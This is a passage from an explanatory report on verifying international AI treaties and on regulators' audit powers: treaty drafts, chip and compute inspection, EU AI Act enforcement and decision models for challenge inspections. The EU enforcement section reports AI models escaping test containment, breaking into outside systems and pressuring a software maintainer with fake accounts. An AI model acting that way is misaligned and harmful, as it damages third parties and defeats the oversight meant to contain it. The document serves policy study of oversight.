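The draft treats insiders as a main source of evidence. It would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk. Governments and employers could not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them over the report, and a government that mistreated a whistleblower would violate the agreement. Confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports would be void, and the technical body would run a channel for anonymous tips. Parties would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families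 asylum and safe travel.

Scher and colleagues added these provisions because neither the NPT nor IAEA safeguards protect whistleblowers from their own governments. They considered paying whistleblowers but left this out of the draft, since governments might see it as paying their citizens to betray them.

Whistleblowers could ease the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe. A government that relied on an engineer's report would not have to reveal what its satellites or intercepts had shown. But the engineer might need protection from colleagues and employers, who could guess the source more easily if few people knew about the secret project.

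### A second text with a larger council

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, includes a related treaty text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes itself as an illustration and acknowledges that its drafters are not experts in international law. Much of it matches the MIRI draft word for word, including most of the whistleblower protections. Its Article X likewise requires a host to give access within 24 hours and to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

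The two texts differ mainly in who runs the system:

| | MIRI's draft agreement | The book's treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Consensus | A majority, or eight of 15 members |
| Who interviews researchers and places auditors in organisations | The United States and China | A new International Superintelligence Agency |
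| Training runs between the two thresholds | American and Chinese inspectors must approve them | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days |
| Information about declared training runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |

Under the book's text, neither the United States nor China could veto an inspection, so the right to inspect would apply to them too. But members would still have to vote to approve each inspection, so even an accuser with good evidence would lose if ten members abstained, as they did on Russia's complaint to the Security Council in 2022.

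The book's text gives the stronger inspection right, but the MIRI draft would probably be easier for the United States and China to accept. Scher and colleagues consider both countries' participation essential, so they designed their council to reflect the two countries' power and gave each a veto. The veto also weakens the right to inspect either country.

### What inspectors could check in a data center

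Other researchers have focused on which promises a government could check, and with what tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model's safety test results are genuine.

Inspectors could start on the first goal almost immediately. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, they would visit data centers, count the chips, look for tampering, check security and install cameras to confirm that no chips leave. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, with the delay showing roughly how far the chip is from each server. This would not require a visit, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers.

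Counting a data center's chips shows how much computing it can do, but not what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to check what the chips are being used for. The operator logs every job, and the other side reruns a sample in a data center that both trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

A strict limit on training makes inspection harder because the operator may have to account for chip time very precisely. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 1.2 days. If the operator accounted for 99 percent of a year's chip time, the remaining 1 percent, or 3.65 days, would be enough for three forbidden runs. To rule out even one, the unexplained share would have to stay below about a third of one percent. If the limit were 100 times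 higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of the year's chip time could go unexplained before there was enough for a forbidden run.

Another method would limit the connections between chips. A data center could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data that a training run across many groups requires. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they would not need to see any code.

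For the third goal, inspectors would have to know that the model they tested was the one the company used. Secure hardware that runs only code approved by both sides could confirm that the models matched, without letting either side copy the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, and that even genuine test results may not show whether a model is dangerous. They conclude that most of their methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

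*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers activities that use thousands of chips for months, and separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors would check that a company had produced its models as it said and that the models met the agreed rules. For example, a treaty might require tests of how much a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. For undeclared computing, inspectors would look for unexplained activity in known data centers and for hidden data centers.

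The report describes six ways to do this, which could back one another up:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think the three human sources could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but rate their effectiveness as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. The chip features and external devices could probably be evaded until researchers had made substantial progress.

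Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refuses to cooperate, others could presume a violation, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. That fits the Washington workshop's view that a serious violator would usually refuse entry.

In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a more cautious assessment, *Verification for International AI Governance*. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special verification hardware in data centers and build a "mutually verified data center". Both sides would check this center's equipment and code, then use it to test claims about secret models or data without revealing them. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even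 after five years.

These judgments differ partly because the reports make different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support, which would let inspectors make up for missing technology by going inside facilities. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work, so verification must protect those secrets. INF inspectors could check a missile without seeing its design by taking neutron readings from outside its canister, but there is no equally simple reading for a training run.

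An earlier proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), borrows more directly from nuclear institutions. It describes an International AI Agency that would build on national regulators and eventually hold trial inspections of data centers. A separate agreement on chips would give each advanced chip an identity number and use random audits to check where the chips were. Countries that did not meet the agency's standards could not import advanced chips. This would give governments a reason to admit inspectors even if they did not trust them, though the incentive would be weaker for a country that can make its own advanced chips.

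### Inspecting a whole lab

AI progress depends on more than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years match what had once taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors could confirm that a company had kept to its computing limit and still miss a large advance. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research as well as training. To check compliance, it suggests that the United States and China interview researchers and place auditors in organisations such as former AI labs.

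In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, proposed a broader right called "Whole-Lab Inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. American and Chinese inspectors would have standing access to the leading labs in each other's countries. They could walk through offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they could not change anything.

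Suppose two jobs each use 2,000 chips for a week. One trains a model to resist manipulation by its users, and the other trains a model to design better AI systems. The chip counts would be identical, and the power readings might be very similar. But an inspector who could read the code, look at the training data and talk to the engineers would have a good chance of telling the jobs apart.

Choussat and Khoja would use this access to enforce detailed limits. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute and find out whether they were meant to make models more capable. They could limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, or stop them from starting training runs. They could also compare a model's abilities before and after post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training. If the model had improved too much, they could block its release.

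No new technology would be needed, because companies already record much of this information. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes. The inspectors could not read it all, so they might have AI agents search it for possible violations. The article suggests using either the company's own agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust. Outside systems would be safer, since a company could alter its own agents to miss what it wanted to hide.

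The most obvious obstacle is trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these already leak through staff who change jobs, published research, spies and hackers, so inspection would not change much. This is the weakest part of their case, because an inspector with permission to read everything could follow a rival's research day by day, while a spy may get some files at some risk. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, governments would reject inspections that reveal this much.

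The article also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors had narrow tasks. At Votkinsk, the Americans could not enter the missile plant or read the designers' correspondence. Whole-lab inspection would give foreign inspectors the kind of access that the missile treaties did not allow.

Inspectors inside a lab would not see work that a government had moved elsewhere. To find it, Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared projects, and using satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden data centers. If either country refused access or later withdrew it, the other could respond with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. The article does not discuss whether inspectors might hesitate to use their access. Standing access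 makes hesitation less likely, since nobody has to request each visit, but an inspector who finds something suspicious must still decide whether to report it.

### How the proposals compare

Most proposals rely on routine or continuous access, and only the two treaty texts spell out a challenge inspection. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes an AI treaty organisation that would also use automatic triggers.

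| Proposal | What inspectors would check | Type of access | Possible with present technology? | Is the risk of disuse discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs and research | Continuous at declared sites; accusatory or prompted by the technical body's analysis at suspected sites | Yes, with inspectors on site | Not in the commentary on challenge inspections |
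| If Anyone Builds It | Chips, training runs and research | The same, but run by an international agency | Relies on much the same methods | Not in the treaty articles |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations, training runs and test results | Routine visits and continuous monitoring | Site visits yes; most other methods need years of research | Not in the executive summary |
| Baker and colleagues | Declared and undeclared computing | Continuous monitoring, interviews and tips | Human sources yes; hardware not reliably | Not in the summary |
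| Harack and colleagues | What data centers compute | Continuous monitoring by hardware | No; yes after five years of effort | Not among the main findings |
| Belfield | Data centers and chip ownership | Routine inspections and random audits | Partly; the institutions may take decades to build | Not among the proposed phases |
| Choussat and Khoja | People, code, research and chips | Standing access | Yes | No, though refusal is |

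### Can AI be counted and capped?

Some critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI is a general-purpose technology that does not suit this method. Their essay, published by an American think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy, points out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". (The essay discloses that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors.)

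Some opponents of a treaty expect that China would cheat while American courts held American companies to the treaty's rules. They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing.

The objection is strong against rules on how people use a model. An inspector who counts chips cannot tell whether a model is writing a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and a copy of the model can run in another building. Harack and colleagues partly agree, since they expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to remain very hard to verify.

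This argument is weaker against limits on training. Large training runs need a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, export controls, works only if governments can keep track of those chips, which they acknowledge is difficult. Their essay describes servers that allegedly reached forbidden buyers through Singapore, and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Such leaks would also weaken a treaty, but a treaty could let inspectors look for smuggled chips in Chinese data centers, which export controls alone do not.

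The prediction that China would cheat is also an argument for inspection, if inspection can work. Dodge and Hochberg think it cannot, because of the secrecy around companies' models and because a government not bound by law can put politics before its commitments. The second reason would have applied to the Soviet Union too, yet American inspectors watched it carry out the INF Treaty.

The line between training and use may matter less as models improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. Their draft treated this as a minor problem because models in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. A year later, Choussat and Khoja considered AI systems that design their own successors the most dangerous path. Much of that work consists of running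 existing models, so inspectors could count every chip in a data center and still not know whether the chips were being used for it.

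## Are regulators using the powers they already have over AI companies?

No treaty gives governments a right to audit AI companies, so the nearest evidence on whether they would use such a right comes from existing law. The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The strictest rules cover the most advanced models, because these may pose "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or AI systems acting outside human control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules through its AI Office. The companies' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

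The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have to comply if they want European customers. The Commission would have no authority over a lab that offered nothing in the EU.

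### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can start by using Article 91 of the Act to request the technical documents that a provider must keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Act says that the AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue with the company first, which leaves little room for the argument, familiar from the Chemical Weapons Convention, that an accuser must consult before doing anything else.

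Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, which is the closest thing in current law to a right to audit AI. It can do so only to check compliance when the company's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which does not require it to question the company first. It must consult a board of representatives from the member states before evaluating a model, but it does not need their approval.

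The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* in July 2026. The Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and access to the computers that host it. Its evaluators can have all the access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators tried. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some specialist testing firms, which often work for the developers. The company may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

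Articles 90 to 93 do not mention entering an office or a data center, or questioning engineers. The Commission might be able to remotely access the computers that host a model. An evaluation could therefore reveal a great deal about a model the Commission knows about, but very little about one a company has kept secret.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Article 90 allows this if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the most strictly regulated group. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an online copy of the panel's rules. That means 31 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. But the members serve as individuals, not as representatives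 of their governments, and the AI Office can act without an alert.

The Commission can also act on tips. When enforcement began, it opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. The Commission promises to keep what it receives confidential, and it can question a company without publicly accusing it.

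If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. In urgent cases, the July rules let it keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same ceiling applies whether a company breaks the rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Like the serious violator imagined at the Washington workshop, an AI company might rather be fined for refusing access than be caught breaking the rules, but it would also risk losing the European market.

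### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission had already spent a year in technical discussions with the companies. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls these discussions a "first tool of choice" and promises to continue them. It reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

The Commission used the mildest of those powers within weeks. In late August it sent information requests to several AI companies, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how the companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and whether they follow the evaluators' advice. The Commission did not name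 the recipients. It left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

The harder case began with two incidents that the companies themselves disclosed. In July, OpenAI said its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

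The scientific panel held a special meeting about such incidents on October 9 and then contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for every instance in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether the EU had been affected and what the companies had since changed. The first question covers more than the known incidents, so the answers could reveal others.

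News reports have used the word "investigation" loosely. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission might open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

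| Step | When the Commission can take it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Several companies on security, OpenAI and Anthropic on the escapes, more than 30 on copyright |
| Evaluation of a model | When answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
| Corrective measure | When necessary and appropriate | None |
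| Formal proceedings | When a company's conduct could lead to a fine | Reported as planned against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Fine | After a deliberate or negligent breach, and a hearing | None |

Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine, but it would not mean that anyone had examined a model. The Commission can evaluate a model without opening proceedings. Since its enforcement powers began in August, it could have requested access to the models involved in the escapes, if the Act covers them.

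So far, the Commission has behaved much like the governments that sent questions to Russia and Sudan without requesting an inspection. But four months is too short to draw conclusions. A regulator that evaluated three models a year on average, at random times, would still have about a 37 percent chance of going four months without an evaluation. By the same calculation, if states requested one challenge inspection every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none between April 1997 and December 2026 would be only about 5 percent. The Commission's questions may also lead to an evaluation, since insufficient answers are one of the two grounds for conducting one.

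### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Both escapes happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 75* reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disagrees, and said in October that the Act covers "the whole life cycle" of these models. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

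The exemption clearly helps a company whose escaped model had never been on the market. It helps much less if the model was already on sale, because it covers only the period before release. The Commission can also point out that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, a duty that would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. But a duty to notify the Commission does not by itself require providers to keep every experiment contained, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide how much the Act covers.

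This matters beyond the two incidents because the treaty proposals most focused on AI systems designing their own successors would have inspectors examine work inside the lab, much of it on unreleased models. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest audit power would not apply to that work until a company decided to sell the result. Even if they are wrong, a company could use their argument to contest a request and delay access.

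### Testing by invitation

Governments have tested advanced models in depth, but mostly with the companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Neither institute had a legal right to the models. Anthropic also offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency before enforcement began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

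The British institute has much more access than an ordinary customer. In a July 2026 test, it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted and published its analysis in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In December it published tests of two OpenAI models, again with safeguards off.

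Voluntary access has produced detailed public findings about particular models, while the EU's compulsory power has not yet produced any. One reason is that companies have less to fear from a tester that cannot fine them. They also benefit from learning about dangerous behaviour before their customers do, and from being able to say that a government has tested their models.

Voluntary testing has the same weakness as Romania's special inspection, which the new government had invited. Companies that open their models to testers are probably not the ones with the most to hide. They can also choose which version to provide, decide how long the testers have, and stop cooperating when the results become inconvenient. The Commission's power is meant for companies that refuse, but nobody has yet tested it against one.

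CAISI, the American institute, also depends on its budget and political support. IFP, an American think tank, has urged Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. The EU has a staffing problem. Pisonero Hernández reports that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

American state laws require companies to report on themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.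 For a company that earns billions, this is a small fraction of what the EU could fine it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee those developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both states rely on disclosure, and neither law gives officials a power like Article 92's to demand a model and test it. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

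A reporting duty has one advantage over an inspection right, which is that it applies even if no official suspects a problem or decides to act. But it covers only what the law defines as an incident. California's category for loss of control covers cases that cause death or injury, so an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may fall outside it. A company can also leave something out of a report, and a state that cannot examine the model will have trouble noticing. IFP wants Congress to pass federal rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers, which would extend these duties across the country without adding a right to inspect.

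### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants American law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

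The evaluators would be permanently present, so the government would not have to accuse a company to see what it was doing. They could also observe work on unreleased models, which the EU may be unable to reach. In both respects, the plan resembles the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk more than a challenge inspection, though the Americans at Votkinsk stayed outside the plant.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry here would be that Anthropic and a few large rivals could afford to comply with rules that kept smaller competitors out. That worry is reasonable when a company proposes its own regulation. IFP, which supports some preparation for slowing risky AI research, also warns against a regulatory system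 that could concentrate power in a few companies.

But the objection is about who would gain from the rules, not whether evaluators would find anything. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as California did when it applied its main requirements only to companies with annual revenues above $500 million. Even with a revenue threshold, evaluators who spend years inside a lab might come to share its views.

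### Pressure from the company's home government

A regulator avoids several of the obstacles that have kept states from requesting challenge inspections. The European Commission does not need to win a vote among governments before it evaluates a model, and OpenAI cannot veto a fine or demand to inspect the Commission in return. If a company refuses an evaluation, the Commission can punish it directly, subject to review by the Court of Justice, whereas a state accusing another under the Chemical Weapons Convention would have to persuade other governments to act.

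But the company's home government can retaliate on its behalf. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. That December, the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under a separate law on online platforms. Later that month, the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law.

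Most of the leading labs are American, so a serious penalty under the AI Act could become a trade dispute. The Commission would then have to weigh the risk from one model against tariffs on unrelated European exports. The fine on X shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite tariff threats. Outsiders cannot tell whether those threats have slowed its work on AI, because it would have little reason to admit that they had.

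## Would an AI inspection right fall into the same disuse?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how they train AI models, and each could demand entry at short notice to a data center or lab it suspected of breaking the limits. Neither government is known to have proposed this. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

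Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. It concludes that mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing. If the two governments did agree on a right to inspect, each would still have to decide whether to use it.

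### When is a request worth making?

A simple rule combines the obstacles that governments have faced under other treaties. A state requests an inspection if:

p × d × B > (1 − p × d) × F + C

Here p is the chance that the other state is violating the agreement, and d is the chance that an inspection would reveal a violation if there is one. B is the value of exposing the violation, F is the harm from an inconclusive result, and C is the harm the accuser suffers from making the accusation, whatever the inspectors find.

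Suppose, for illustration, p is 0.6, d is 0.3, B is 100, F is 15 and C is 10. The chance of exposing a violation is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent, so the expected benefit is 18. The expected loss is 82 percent of 15, plus 10, or 22.3. Because the expected loss is larger, the government does not request an inspection, even though it thinks the other state is probably cheating.

If inspections were as routine as they were under the missile treaties, where each side had a yearly quota and could use it without accusing anyone, F might fall to 2 and C to 1. The expected benefit would still be 18, but the expected cost would be only about 2.6, so the government would send its inspectors. It would need to be only 10 percent sure of a violation before asking for an inspection, compared with more than 72 percent at the higher costs.

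The rule compares an inspection with doing nothing, but governments usually have other options. If sanctions or a private warning would achieve most of what an inspection could, only the extra benefit counts towards B. For example, the United States could punish Sudan's army without an inspection, so it had little to gain from one. A refusal raises d if others treat it as proof of a violation, but if they accept the host's excuse, the accuser incurs F.

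### Would Washington or Beijing fear the response?

If the United States or China requested an inspection, the other could demand entry to one of the requester's data centers the next day. This would harm both countries more than a counter-request under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspectors might learn how a leading AI lab trains its best models, which is more sensitive than the few industrial recipes they might learn at a chemical plant.

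On the other hand, either country could respond to a refusal without the UN Security Council. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement under which two countries pause AI development and either may secretly resume. If one catches the other in time, it can resume its own development. In Gan's example, which also uses illustrative numbers, the strategic position it regains by resuming is worth 1.2, and the extra spending and risk come to 0.8, so its threat to resume is credible.

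But that response would end the pause. Each country in the example gets 2.5 from an agreement that holds and 1.0 from a race. If a mistaken accusation made the agreement collapse, the accuser would lose 1.5, so a government that valued the agreement would have a reason to keep a suspicion to itself if it was unsure.

Waiting is also dangerous. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. The country that was behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. A few days between a request and an inspection therefore matter much less than the months a government may spend deciding whether to make the request. If the United States held evidence of a secret AI project for 20 months, as it did with part of the Sudan dossier,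 the project could already have overtaken the United States.

Gan's model leaves out the decision to accuse. The two countries pay for monitoring that produces truthful findings at random intervals, and the complying country then decides only whether to resume development. Deterring a secret project at the start of the pause takes about 0.032 findings a month, and each country is willing to pay for up to about 0.056. If governments acted on only half of their findings, they would need twice as many, about 0.064 a month. That is more than either would pay for, so in this example a reluctance to accuse would make the agreement unworkable.

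### Data centers

A state requesting an inspection has to name the site, and large data centers are much easier to find than small chemical laboratories. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and that satellites reliably detect sites above that size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. One program for recognising data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

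Governments can also count chips, since few companies make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect a fuller search would still leave about a million unaccounted for, and they warn that a state trying to hide a data center might conceal one with 10,000 chips or more.

A country that accused another of running an undeclared data center could cite a commercial satellite picture as evidence without exposing a spy. If the treaty required both countries to declare every large cluster, inspectors who found 10,000 chips in an undeclared building would have proof of a violation. Finding none would also be informative, because a large cluster, like the reactor that the Americans looked for at Kumchang-ri, is hard to remove in a few days.

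It is much harder to show that a declared data center is doing something forbidden. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Because the presence of chips doesn't prove a violation, inspectors have to judge what the chips are being used for. Chlorine also has civilian uses, but inspectors can look for bombs made to spread it. They can't tell from a chip what it computed last month, so they would have to rely on compute accounting, which depends on the operator's records.

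Better instruments are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Until then, governments would have to rely heavily on physical visits, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as established but invasive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors in a data center could learn about its hardware, its vulnerabilities and its security systems. A host could reasonably fear that a rival would use this knowledge to steal models or sabotage the site.

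### Labs

A few companies develop the most advanced models, and their office locations are well known. The difficulty is showing what their researchers are working on. Baker and colleagues rate AI chips as having a relatively large physical footprint, and algorithms and training data as having a small one.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on a bigger cluster, which is easier to find.

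People are therefore a more promising source of evidence. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of key researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Of the 28 methods in the paper, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at uncovering secret projects. A sudden improvement in a company's models could also suggest a violation, though it would not prove one.

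These sources are harder to use in public than a satellite picture, because an inspection request could expose the person who gave the tip. The inspectors would also have to decide whether the work counted as forbidden research, and they might need help from specialists whom AI companies pay far more than inspectors earn. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

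The number of people involved may also shrink. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and Scher expects they may do most or all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. An AI system cannot be bribed or persuaded to defect as an engineer can, and it is easy to copy to another site. But its owners may keep records of everything it does, and monitoring it would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring employees.

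Scher proposes international search warrants that would borrow from the right to a challenge inspection, and acknowledges that no state has ever used that right. The decision rule suggests that lab inspections could go unused too. The next table keeps p at 0.6 and B at 100 and varies only d. The values of d are guesses based on how hard each violation would be to show.

| Suspicion | d | Expected benefit | Expected cost if F = 15 and C = 10 | Expected cost if F = 2 and C = 1 |
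|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undeclared data center | 0.9 | 54 | 16.9 | 1.9 |
| A forbidden training run in a declared data center | 0.3 | 18 | 22.3 | 2.6 |
| Forbidden research in a lab | 0.1 | 6 | 24.1 | 2.9 |

Under the higher cost estimates, a government would request an inspection only of the undeclared data center. Under the lower estimates, it would request all three inspections. If these guesses are roughly right, a right to inspect on suspicion would be useful against hidden clusters, but governments would rarely invoke it to examine research.

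### Arriving too late

Even a successful inspection may come too late. If inspectors find a chemical stockpile after many years, the state can still destroy it, as Syria's new authorities have begun to do. But once a company has finished a model and copied it, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only at that point.

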